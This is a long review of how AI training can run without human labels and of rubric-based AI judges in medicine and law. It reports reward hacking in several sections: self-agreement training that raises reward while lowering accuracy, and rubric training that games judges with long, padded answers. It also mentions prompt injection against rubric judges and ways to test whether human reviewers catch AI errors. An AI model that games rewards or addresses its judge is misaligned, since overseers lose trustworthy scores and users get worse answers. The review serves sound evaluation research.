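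Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, had a 4B model attempt each of 83 competition problems 32 times and treated the most common answer as correct. They gave a frozen copy of the model a solution that reached this answer, and the copy produced probabilities for every word of the model's attempts. The model learned to match these probabilities without seeing the solution.

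The model's score on the 83 problems rose from 66.0% to 76.5%. Its average across four benchmarks, three of which it hadn't trained on, rose from 43.1% to 49.4%. When the same method used true solutions, the average was 49.7%.

After this training, the model solved some problems that it had previously missed in all 32 attempts. This is only weak evidence of more than sharpening, because a model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries has a 72% chance of missing it in all 32. The model's most common answers also became more accurate on some benchmarks, which is better evidence because those answers would have stayed the same if the model had only grown more confident. The method did harm where most of the model's answers were confidently wrong. A second round of training added at most a point, and a third undid that gain.

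Training methods that don't use human labels still draw on human judgement. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that the missing supervision comes from the pretraining text. If so, these methods should do well in subjects that people have explained many times, such as school mathematics. A model can't use them to learn about events too recent to be in that text, such as a court ruling from last week.

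Some projects try to remove more of the human contribution. In *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), a model receives only the names of topics and writes both the problems and the answers. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) replaced human text in pretraining with data from automatically generated programs. The models became steadily better at predicting natural data as computing power increased, but they are a proof of concept and far from being useful assistants.

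### When agreement stops tracking the truth

Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself can work for a while and then fail. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain why. Suppose a model gives its most common answer to a problem with probability $p$, and training rewards that answer. A full update changes the probability to

$$p' = \frac{c\,p}{c\,p + (1-p)}$$

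where $c$ is greater than 1 and grows with the strength of the reward. With $c = 2$, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 57%, then 73%, then 84%. The formula is the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

He et al. trained a 1.7B model this way on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first it matched or outperformed a model trained on true answers. Later its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, which is reward hacking. They tried five rewards based on the model's confidence or the agreement between its answers, and nearly every setting eventually failed. One reward led the model to write very short answers, and two others led it to repeat itself. The most stable settings lasted about 1,000 training steps.

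Training stayed stable on 128 problems or fewer but broke down on 512 or more. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) attributes this to the problems sharing the model's parameters, so that a change that increases agreement on one problem also shifts the model's answers to others. With few problems, the model settles on an answer to each before these shifts build up, but with many, it settles too slowly and the shifts dominate. In a small model, the failure disappeared when Ding removed the shared shift from training and returned when Ding restored it.

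Adding some true answers is a more practical remedy. *DE-Venus* (2026) reports that the best method without labels averaged 42.7%, while a method with a tenth of the labels reached 47.9%, about level with the 46.7% from standard training on all of them. *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that models trained without labels could fail after reaching their best score, while those that also had some true answers kept improving steadily. So a training programme may need far fewer expert answers than it has problems, provided those answers are reliable.

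A model can also keep improving for longer when its solutions are easy to check. He and colleagues tried a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, so checking a solution takes only simple arithmetic. A model that judged its own solutions improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. Progress can go much further with a perfect check. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, used the proof checker Lean to train a 7B model that solved more theorem-proving problems than a 671B one.

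### Self-critique without an outside check

Models can also criticise and revise their work during a single conversation, without any training. DeVilling (2025), in *The Mirror Loop*, tested this with GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, three small models from 2024. In each of 144 sequences, a model spent ten rounds trying to improve its own answer to an arithmetic, code, explanation or reflection task. Half the sequences included one outside check, such as a calculation or a fact, in the third round.

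DeVilling measured how much of the text changed in each round of revision. Without an outside check, the amount was 55% lower by rounds six and seven than in the first two. In the sequences with a check, it rose by 28% immediately afterwards, and the models kept revising in later rounds.

These figures measure how much a model rewrites its answers, not whether the answers improve. A model with a correct answer should stop changing it, and a model that has just received a new fact will rewrite its answer to include it. Accuracy matters more, and without the check it stayed flat or fell slightly in arithmetic and code over the ten rounds.

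A broader survey by Chen and colleagues supports this. It describes an influential earlier finding that models mostly can't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse. Almost every new system in the survey therefore adds an outside signal, for example by running code or looking up a source. In one translation study the survey cites, revision improved style and fluency much more than faithfulness to the original. Self-correction works better when the task has explicit constraints that the model can check. Knights and Knaves puzzles have such constraints, which may be why revision helped the larger Gemma models.

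### What happens when models train on generated data

Model collapse is the decline in quality that can follow when each generation of models trains on more and more output from earlier ones. (Some researchers also use the name for the failure of majority voting described above, which is a separate problem.)

Rare things tend to disappear first. Suppose one sentence in every thousand in a training set mentions a certain rare disease. If a model learns this frequency perfectly and writes 1,000 sentences, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease. If none does, and developers replace the original data with those sentences, the next model can't learn about the disease from its training data, and neither can the models after it.

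*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that developers can avoid model collapse by adding generated data to the original data instead of replacing it. If each generation adds as much text as there was at the start, all the original human text is still there after nine generations and makes up a tenth of the total.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) shows that a model trained on a mixture of real and generated data generally does worse than one trained on the same amount of purely real data, unless the generated share shrinks to almost nothing. This is compatible with the more hopeful result that errors don't keep growing from one generation to the next. *Position* (2025) draws this distinction in its review of the dispute.

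Developers should therefore keep the human answers and corrections they have collected, even after models can produce similar ones. In its summary of the research, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also stresses keeping the proportion of real data high enough.

### A theorem about judging self-improvements

The experiments above test how well particular models judge. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, published in October, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) proved a limit on any automatic judge of the changes an AI system proposes to itself. They call such a judge a gate, meaning a program that examines a proposed update and always finishes by accepting or rejecting it. They showed that no gate can accept every real improvement and reject everything else across all possible updates.

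The proof constructs an update that the gate must misjudge. The original program fails at some task, so its score is 0. The updated program runs the gate on its own code and then does the opposite of the gate's verdict. If the gate accepts the update, the updated program fails the task and scores 0, so the gate has accepted an update that is no improvement. If the gate rejects the update, the updated program succeeds and scores 1, so the gate has rejected a real improvement. Kleene's recursion theorem, a classic result in the theory of computation, guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.

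Adding randomness to the gate doesn't help, even if the gate is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time. Keeping the gate secret makes the update that defeats it harder to find, but that update still exists.

The theorem makes strong assumptions: programs may run for any length of time, updates can depend on the gate, and the gate must be right about every possible update. The theorem doesn't show how often a real gate would fail, or that models can't improve themselves. It rules out only meeting both guarantees at once. A gate that rejects every update, for example, never accepts a bad one.

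The theorem doesn't apply to a gate that consults a person, because a person isn't a program of the kind it describes. This leaves a role for human judgement, but it isn't evidence that people would make fewer mistakes.

The theorem also stops applying when an improvement means a higher score within a fixed number of computing steps and the system proposes a fixed number of updates. The gate can then run every candidate up to the limit and compare the scores. The update from the proof no longer works. It would have to run the entire gate inside itself, which takes longer than the limit allows, so it scores 0.

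The gate's guarantee then covers only the score it measures. Moser and colleagues show how that score can mislead even when the program isn't gaming it. Suppose a program can do ten tasks, but all too slowly to finish within the time limit, so it scores 0. Each update makes it fast enough at one more task but unable to do another. After five updates, its score has risen to 5, but it can do only five tasks. The gate measured the score correctly each time. To catch such losses, Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit.

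## Using rubrics and AI judges to make human judgement go further

Most professional tasks have no answer key that a developer could use in training. Written criteria and an AI judge can take its place, so the expert's workload grows with the number of tasks but hardly with the number of answers.

### From general principles to rubrics

InstructGPT had depended on people to rank its answers. In December 2022, Anthropic published a method called Constitutional AI that replaced part of this labour. Anthropic's researchers wrote a short list of principles about avoiding harm, in plain English. In the first stage, a model answered provocative requests, criticised its answers against a principle and rewrote them, and was then trained on the rewritten versions. In the second stage, called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model compared pairs of answers and chose the one that better fitted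 a principle. Anthropic trained the reward model on these choices instead of human comparisons about harmlessness, though people still supplied the comparisons about helpfulness.

One list of principles covers every request, which keeps the method cheap. But a judge can't tell from a principle such as "choose the more accurate answer" which facts matter in a particular case. Developers therefore began to write a separate rubric for each prompt. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) traces this practice back to Constitutional AI.

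The extra detail can make a large difference. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of automatic grading in law, describes models that graded German criminal-law answers without a sample solution or a rubric, and gave marks almost unrelated to the human marks. In another study, GPT-5's agreement with human graders was 0.31 in criminal law and 0.58 in public law, on a scale where 1 is perfect. With the sample solution and the marking scheme, agreement rose to 0.60 and 0.91. The study was small, and the same additions lowered GPT-5.1's agreement with the graders, so a rubric doesn't help every judge.

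### Scoring two answers about a baby's fever

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot what to do about a ten-week-old baby with a temperature of 38.5°C. Doctors treat fever at this age as urgent because it may be the only sign of a serious infection. A paediatrician might write the rubric below. Its weights can range from −10 to 10, the scale used in *PRBench* (2025), a set of expert rubrics for law and finance.

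| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get the baby to a doctor or hospital now | +10 | Yes | No |
| Lists the signs that call for an ambulance | +8 | No | Yes |
| Explains how to keep the baby fed and hydrated | +6 | No | Yes |
| Explains how to confirm the temperature | +6 | No | Yes |
| Recommends ibuprofen or aspirin | −8 | No | No |

Answer A is two sentences long. It tells the parent to go to hospital now, because a fever at ten weeks needs tests even if the baby seems well. Answer B fills a page with advice on thermometers, feeding, wet nappies and when to call an ambulance, then suggests seeing a doctor if the fever lasts more than two days.

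The AI judge receives the question, an answer and the criteria, and returns a yes or no for each criterion. A program then computes

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\text{sum of the positive weights}}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$ and $s_i$ is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Answer A scores 10/30, or 33%. Answer B scores 20/30, or 67%, although a parent who followed it could lose the child. Training on this reward would make answers like B more common.

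Raising the first weight to 30 would put the two answers in the right order, with 60% for A and 40% for B, but it would not fix the rubric. If B ended by telling the parent to go to hospital, it would score 100%, even though a frightened parent might never read that far.

### The expert hours a rubric saves

In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026), twenty clinicians writing rubrics for an AI tool that drafts medical notes spent a median of 18 minutes on each case. Rating answers took less time in *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), where lawyers took a median of 4.7 minutes to score an answer against an existing rubric and 1.9 minutes to choose between two answers.

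Imagine a training run with 1,000 prompts in which the model writes 16 answers to each prompt on each of five passes, or 80,000 answers in all. These times give the following totals:

| Work for the experts | Hours |
|---|---|
| Write 1,000 rubrics at 18 minutes each | 300 |
| Write 1,000 rubrics at three hours each | 3,000 |
| Compare the 80,000 answers in 40,000 pairs | 1,280 |
| Score all 80,000 answers one by one | 6,300 |

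The three-hour figure comes from a Chinese legal benchmark in Nagl's review and covers writing the task as well as its rubric. A rubric that takes 18 minutes saves time from the fourth answer onwards. One that takes three hours needs about 38 answers to save time, and comparing pairs by hand would be faster for a single run. But the rubric can also grade the next model, while the comparisons apply only to the answers the experts saw. These ratios are rough because the times come from different professions and tasks.

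Many rubrics also fail their first test. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), each clinician picked the best and worst of several notes before writing a rubric. The team accepted the rubric only if the AI judge scored the best note above the worst in all three runs. Of 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 passed. The team then used 1,646 of these to score notes more than 216,000 times while testing seven versions of the product. At the lawyers' pace, people would have needed about 17,000 hours to do this scoring.

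### HealthBench and training on rubrics

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known rubric benchmark in medicine. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) describes how 262 physicians from 60 countries helped build HealthBench's 5,000 health conversations. Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation, along with 34 shared criteria, such as whether an answer makes an emergency referral clear.

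OpenAI also collected evidence on whether its AI judge, GPT-4.1, could apply the shared criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that physicians made 60,896 judgements of whether an answer met a criterion. GPT-4.1 agreed with them about as often as they agreed with one another, 55% to 75% of the time. A judge can therefore match the average physician and still give rather noisy judgements.

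Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested whether such rubrics could be used to train models as well as to evaluate them. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on another 1,000. In the versions trained with rubrics, GPT-4o-mini read the criteria and gave each answer one overall rating, which served as the reward.

| Source of the training signal | HealthBench score |
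|---|---|
| Expert answers to imitate | 20.4% |
| AI judge's rating, with no guidance | 23.9% |
| AI judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a model, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric by a model, from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The last two rows suggest that experts can save time by writing or approving one good answer and letting a model turn it into criteria. Results from Shah and colleagues also suggest this. Model-written rubrics cost about a thousandth as much as clinicians' rubrics and, in later versions of the product, ranked notes in much the same way. Part of that agreement was an artefact, because by then most notes scored close to 100%, which made the rankings less meaningful.

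Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both to supply the reward and to grade the final test, so the scores may partly reflect flaws that the model fails to notice.

### How closely AI judges agree with experts

Studies often report agreement as Cohen's κ, which is 0 when two evaluators agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The medical figure below is a median from *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), and the psychosis figures come from *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026). The science figures come from *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) and *DeepSurvey* (2026), and the law figures come from Nagl's review.

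| Task | AI judge with experts | Experts with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, ten studies | 0.78 | Not pooled |
| Replies to users who show signs of psychosis | 0.56 to 0.75 | Not given |
| Proposed scientific laws | 0.77 to 0.84 | 0.62 to 0.91 |
| AI-written surveys of research | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| US legal research | 0.71 to 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Chinese legal consultations and exams | 0.59 | Not reported |

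The US legal figures are an uneven comparison, though they seem to show the AI judges outdoing the lawyers. Each AI judge was compared with the majority view of three lawyers, which is steadier than any one lawyer's view. The choice of reference can matter a great deal. In one of the healthcare studies, an AI judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51%.

An average can also conceal low agreement on individual criteria. For the psychosis replies, a panel of three AI judges reached an agreement of 0.74 overall, but between 0.34 and 0.97 on individual criteria. *MeditronFO* (2026), a project that adapts open models to medicine, compared an AI judge with clinicians who had read the same pairs of answers. Agreement was 0.61 on which answer was clinically sounder and 0.31 on which was safer. On safety, the clinicians agreed with one another no better than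 the judge agreed with them.

AI judges' most worrying errors are the ones they make confidently. Nagl describes a Polish study in which an AI judge gave three model-written legal rulings between 85 and 90 points out of 100, even though it had the exam committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis. The committee had failed all three for fundamental errors, giving them between 8 and 37 points. In a Thai study, examiners split over how to read a grading rule, and 22 of 26 AI judges matched or came close to the majority's reading. None reproduced the minority's reading, although it was defensible.

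### Known biases of AI judges

Length has the best-documented effect on scores. Long answers tend to score higher, partly because judges favour them and partly because they touch on more criteria. Newer HealthBench results therefore often include a deduction for length. On HealthBench Hard, a difficult subset, the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) deducts about 3.9 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points for answers shorter than that. KMed-31B's answers averaged 4,100 characters, while GPT-5.6 Sol's averaged 1,700. KMed-31B would lead by about 42 to 39 without the adjustment, but trails by about 25 to 41 with it.

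The order of two answers can also change an AI judge's verdict. In the MeditronFO comparison, swapping the order changed Gemma-4-31B's verdict on at least 8% of pairs and Nemotron's on at least 21%. The remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie.

Some AI judges are more lenient than others. The model gpt-oss-120b scored 53.0 on HealthBench with GPT-4.1 as judge, 59.9 with Gemma-4-31B and 69.3 with Qwen3-30B. Developers can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount from a judge's scores, because Gemma-4-31B was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on the criteria for individual conversations and stricter on those shared across conversations. HealthBench scores from different judges are therefore not comparable.

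Finally, a judge may follow instructions in the answer it is grading. Nagl cites a test of rubric judges in which planted instructions succeeded in 57% of attempts on average. In training, this gives the model being trained an incentive to address the judge instead of the user.

### When the score rises and the answers get worse

Rubrics and AI judges are open to reward hacking too. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites an early example of over-optimisation in RLHF, in which training against a reward model beyond a certain point lowered the score from a more trustworthy reward model.

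Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much of the credit a model gains during training comes from a judge's mistakes. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on medical and scientific rubrics, using GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one in others. Every 25 steps, they had three frontier models check the credit on criteria for which the model had just begun to earn it.

With the weak judge, all three rejected 39% of the new credit in medicine early on and 65% later. The model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the training reward was still rising. With the strong judge, the share all three rejected stayed between 15% and 21%, and the HealthBench score kept improving. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes. They gave credit for meeting only half of a two-part requirement, for claims the answer only implied, or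 for mentioning the topic without making the specific point.

Problems remained even with a better judge. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three frontier models compare the medical model trained with the strong judge to the original. The frontier models chose the trained model on 86% of prompts when they could see the rubric, but chose the original on 78% when they could not. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% penalised errors or unwanted material. Models made both comparisons, so the evidence would be stronger if physicians repeated them.

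*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) comes closer to that by testing models on physician-written criteria that were not used in training. Rubric training raised a 4B model's score on HealthBench's detailed criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on the held-out physician criteria, which assess whether the answer gets the main decision right. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case, including one against burying the referral.

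The incentive to add detail was visible before any training. In edited answers to 300 clinical cases, naming one more specific item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A revised rubric grouped the same criteria and gave points for a group only if the answer met all of them and did nothing seriously wrong, such as delaying urgent care. Training on the grouped rubrics raised the detailed score to 35.0 and the physician score to 36.8. The physician score was better than with ordinary rubric training but still well below that of the untrained model, whose short, cautious answers did well on the physician criteria but missed many details.

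Rubric training doesn't always have this effect. On writing tasks, AI judges that saw no rubric almost always preferred the trained model. The damage was greatest in medicine, where one decision can matter more than everything else in the answer.

A developer can also estimate when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. That likelihood rises as the model learns the rubric's criteria. In their runs, it peaked at about the same point as the frontier models' scores, and measuring it took no expert time. However, this measure can't show whether the criteria themselves are wrong.

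### What the author of a rubric didn't foresee

These experiments give good support to Al-Dahle's objection that a rubric captures only what its author knew to measure. Yang and colleagues tested it directly by having Claude Opus 4.6 answer 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality. Fifty-one practising lawyers judged the answers, scoring some against expert rubrics and comparing others in pairs. The ranking from the comparisons had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, compared with 0.15 for the ranking from the rubrics.

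Some of that gap has little to do with tacit expertise. The better answers were usually longer, and after reversing which answer was longer, the team estimated that length accounted for about two-thirds of the lawyers' preference for better answers. These rubrics may also have distinguished poorly between answers, since answers of different quality received the same mark on about three-quarters of the criteria. But some clinicians in the medical-notes project reported similar trouble, saying that parts of their reasoning were hard to turn into criteria.

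The objection is strongest against a rubric that nobody revises. In *CLR-voyance* (2026), a clinician reviewed the rubrics for 52 hospital cases and added 30 criteria across 17 of the cases. At 18 minutes a case, that review would take about 16 hours. The best time to repeat it is after some training, when an expert can look for bad answers among the highest-scoring ones and add the criteria that the rubric was missing.

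Experts can also reveal a missing criterion even if they can't name it. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) infers missing aspects of quality from overall preferences between answers. Yang and colleagues collected 51 comparisons per task, which would take experts about 100 minutes at the median pace. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) needs no extra judgements. It leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step so that the model can't optimise for one fixed list. This makes the existing criteria harder to exploit, but it can't add a criterion that nobody wrote.

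The judge also needs fresh checks. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) checked its judge on 159 answers, three for each of 53 conditions. Three senior physicians who had not written the rubrics independently graded every answer, for a total of 477 reviews. A fourth settled disagreements. The judge passed if its agreement was no lower than the bottom quarter of the physicians' range, or if its margin of error included their average.

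A sample of this size gives a good estimate of typical agreement but can easily miss rare failures. If the judge makes a dangerous mistake on one answer in a hundred, there is a 20% chance that none of the 159 answers shows it. Training also changes the model's answers, so developers should draw a new sample from the current model. The reviewers should give an overall verdict as well as grading each criterion, because the rubric itself may be bad even if the judge applies it perfectly.

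### Sending only hard cases to people

Another way to save expert time is to let the AI judge settle easy cases and send the rest to people. In the HealthBench data, physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. At that rate, even if a program could pick out exactly the cases physicians would disagree on, the imaginary training run would produce 18,000 of them, which would take experts about 1,400 hours to score. Sending hard cases to people is therefore more practical for a final evaluation, or for a sample of the training answers, than for every answer in training.

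Existing programs are far from perfect at picking out disputed cases. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict disagreement from features such as the length of the answer and the wording of the criterion. Their best predictor ranked a disputed case above an undisputed one 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If its scores follow bell curves, experts would have to read about 73% of all cases to catch 80% of the disputed ones. A predictor for diabetic eye scans ranked the disputed case higher 78% of the time. Under the same assumption, experts would still have to read about half of all cases to catch 80% of the disputed ones.

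Improving the questions may help more than improving the routing. Cases with missing information or ambiguous wording had about two and a half times the odds of a dispute, whereas real medical uncertainty made no difference. A developer can fix such a case once by adding the missing facts. Changing the order of the answers is also an easy way to look for hard cases, because a change in the judge's verdict is a warning sign, but it misses errors that the judge makes consistently. The failed Polish rulings scored at least 85, so nothing would have marked them as hard. Any routing scheme therefore needs experts to check a random sample of the cases it treats as easy.

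### How much work has a benchmark

All these methods start with someone writing tests for a particular kind of work, and most kinds of work don't have any yet. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matches the prompts in 29 AI benchmarks to the US government's list of 18,797 work tasks in 923 occupations. It counts a task as covered if at least five prompts match it. By that measure, the benchmarks cover 924 tasks, or about 5%, and reach 208 occupations. Mercor estimates that 90% of American working hours go to tasks with little or no coverage.

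Coverage is very uneven. It reaches 29 of 36 computing and mathematical occupations but only 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations. Lawyers' tasks are heavily covered. AI could affect the work of legal secretaries and court clerks just as much, but their tasks have almost no coverage.

Mercor sells expert work to AI developers, so it benefits if the gaps look large. It acknowledges that its choice of benchmarks also lowers the count. The map leaves out benchmarks that models have nearly mastered, limits the number per field, and includes only those in which a model carries out work, which excludes question-and-answer tests such as HealthBench. Many of the uncovered tasks are physical work that a language model can't do.

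Covering each uncovered task with five rubrics would require about 89,000 rubrics. At 18 minutes each, they would take 27,000 hours to write, or about 13 years of full-time work for one person. At three hours each, they would take about 134 years. Either total is small for an industry of this size, but the rubric writers would have to come from hundreds of occupations, including many for which nobody has tried to write down what good work looks like.

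## Testing whether evaluators can catch the errors that matter

An experienced lawyer may write a good rubric for contract clauses and still miss the mistakes a particular model makes in them. A detection test checks for this directly. The evaluator judges a mix of good and bad work without knowing which is which, and the tester compares the verdicts with answers established beforehand.

### Setting up a detection test

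To test whether its programmers can safely review code written by an AI model, a company needs a more specific question than whether they can spot bad code. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) recommends specifying the class of error, how soon the reviewers must catch it, and what information they will have. The company might choose code changes that let one customer read another's records, and allow 20 minutes for each change.

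The company then needs good and bad changes that the reviewers haven't seen. The most realistic bad changes are ones the model wrote that later leaked records or that specialists rejected after a long examination. If there are too few of these, the company can plant errors in code it has otherwise verified. Planting makes the right answer certain, but the test covers only the kinds of error someone thought to plant. A reviewer who notices every permission check a colleague deleted may still overlook the model's stranger mistakes.

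Each reviewer judges some changes with the usual AI help and others without it. No reviewer should see the same change twice, because the second look is easier. For each condition, the company records the hit rate (the share of bad changes the reviewer rejects) and the false-alarm rate (the share of good changes the reviewer rejects). It needs both because a reviewer who rejected everything would have a perfect hit rate.

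### How d′ separates skill from caution

Suppose reviewer A rejects 80% of bad changes and 30% of good ones, while reviewer B rejects 60% of bad changes and 5% of good ones. A catches more errors, but perhaps only because A rejects more of everything. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), measures how well a reviewer tells bad work from good, regardless of how readily they reject work.

The measure assumes that each change looks more or less suspicious to the reviewer, who rejects it if the suspicion passes some threshold. Suspicion of the good changes follows a bell curve. Suspicion of the bad changes follows another curve of the same width, further to the right. d′ is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations, so a reviewer who can't tell good from bad has a d′ of 0. The two rates are enough to calculate it:

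$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

Here $z(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a proportion $p$ of the curve to its left. Half the curve lies to the left of the mean, so $z(0.5)$ is 0. Only 5% lies to the left of −1.645, so $z(0.05)$ is −1.645.

By this measure, A scores 1.37 and B scores 1.90, so B is the better judge. If B were as quick to reject as A, wrongly rejecting 30% of the good changes, it would catch about 92% of the bad ones.

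Gan and Gan work through an example with a simulated organisation, whose reviewers can use an automated checker:

| | Errors caught | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers alone | 50% | 5% | 0 − (−1.645) = 1.645 |
| Reviewers with the checker | 91.1% | 5% | 1.348 − (−1.645) = 2.993 |

If the reviewers and the checker have independent evidence, and the reviewers make full use of both, the square of the combined d′ is the sum of the squares of their separate d′ values. In this example, the combined d′ of 2.993 has a square of 8.96, and the reviewers' own d′ of 1.645 has a square of 2.71. That leaves 6.25 for the checker, or a d′ of 2.5. With the same 5% false alarms, the checker alone would catch about 80% of the errors.

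The company can test this prediction by scoring the checker alone on the same cases. If the checker catches 80% alone and the reviewers catch 80% with its help, the reviewers are adding nothing. They may be noticing only what the checker notices or deferring to it. Some shortfall from the prediction is normal if the checker reports only pass or fail, because a graded score carries more information.

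### What a test with 200 cases can show

With 100 bad cases and 100 good ones, the d′ of 1.645 has a standard error of about 0.25, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.16 to 2.13. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the reviewers might therefore catch anywhere from 31% to 69% of the errors.

That is precise enough for the company to be confident that these reviewers would catch fewer than 90% of errors at the same false-alarm rate. Catching 90% takes a d′ of 2.926, which is five standard errors higher. But the test can't distinguish these reviewers from reviewers who catch 45%, so it would miss a small decline in skill from one test to the next. If two reviewers each took a test of this size, their d′ scores would need to differ by about 0.7, roughly the difference between catching 50% and 75% of errors, before the company could rule out chance.

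Most of the uncertainty comes from the good cases. Only about five of the 100 produce a false alarm, so one or two more would change the estimate considerably. Using 400 good cases instead of 100 reduces the standard error to 0.16, whereas using 400 bad cases reduces it only to 0.22.

An especially dangerous error needs its own test. If only five of the 100 bad cases involve it, a reviewer who misses all five can still catch 95% of the total.

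### Psychiatrists who disagreed on principle

A detection test needs settled answers, but in some fields experts disagree about which answers are correct. In the study by Jafari and colleagues, three psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes, then rated four AI models' answers to 90 mental health prompts on eight five-point scales, including correctness, empathy and the likelihood of harm.

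This study's measure of agreement is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between the answers. It was 27% across all the scales but only 9% for "boundaries", which concerned how clearly an answer explained the limits of what an AI can do.

Averaging would help if the disagreement were noise. Each psychiatrist would then be aiming at the same correct score and missing it at random, so their errors would partly cancel. If one rating has reliability $r$, the average of $k$ ratings has reliability

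$$\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

With $r = 0.269$, three psychiatrists give 0.525, as Jafari and colleagues report. Nine would give about 0.77, which researchers usually call excellent.

The disagreement about boundaries, though, was systematic. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers a 2. Another gave 170 answers a 4, and the first gave 163 of those a 2. Interviews showed that the stricter psychiatrist gave a high mark only when an answer reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

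Both standards are defensible, but averaging the two scores gives a 3, which rates the answer as middling when neither psychiatrist thought it was. Hiring another psychiatrist with the stricter view would lower the average to 2.7 without revealing anything new about the answer. More ratings make such an average steadier, but it still depends on whom the developer hired.

The developer has to decide whether its model should always say that it is an AI, because measurement can't settle that question. Once it has decided, checking an answer for that statement is easy. Jafari and colleagues recommend training methods that preserve the experts' disagreement instead of averaging it away.

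The study can't show how much of the disagreement came from clinical philosophy and how much from personal habit, because only one psychiatrist represented each approach. The paper also describes the harm scales inconsistently, with 5 as the best score in one place and the most harmful in another. This makes it hard to tell whether the strictest psychiatrist saw more danger than the others or less.

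When experts disagree, a developer can check whether their ratings are noisy or their standards differ by having each expert rate some of the same answers again a few weeks later. Experts who contradict their earlier ratings are rating noisily. Those who repeat their ratings but differ from their colleagues are probably applying a different standard, and the developer should ask them what it is.

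### When the model is right and the answer key is wrong

Experts can agree on what counts as correct and still get the answer wrong. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists in theoretical physics for *TheoPhysEval*. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. The specialists supplied their own solutions, and the team reworked the problems so that the answers were hard-to-guess numbers.

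OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web access, solved 49 of the 50. At first it appeared to have failed several more, but when the team went back to the specialists, the specialists found subtle errors in their own solutions. In each case, Astra's answer matched the corrected one.

The specialists had made mistakes on problems they had chosen in their own fields, but they could still recognise a mistake once the model's answer gave them a reason to look for it. So when a strong model and an expert disagree, the developer should have both answers checked before counting either as an error. Otherwise, mistakes in the answer key will distort tests of error detection as well as training. If five of 100 cases labelled bad are actually good, a perfect reviewer will seem to miss 5% of the errors.

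Mistakes in benchmark questions, reference answers and grading are common. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists audit six physics benchmarks, each working in their own subfield. Of 308 supposed model errors, only 19 were real. In 194 cases the question or the reference answer was faulty, and in 95 the grader had rejected a correct answer. One automatic grader gave no credit for a rope tension of $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ because the reference answer was written as $\sqrt{6}P/18$, which is the same quantity. One question asked for an energy without specifying which of two conventions to use, and the two give answers that differ by a factor of four.

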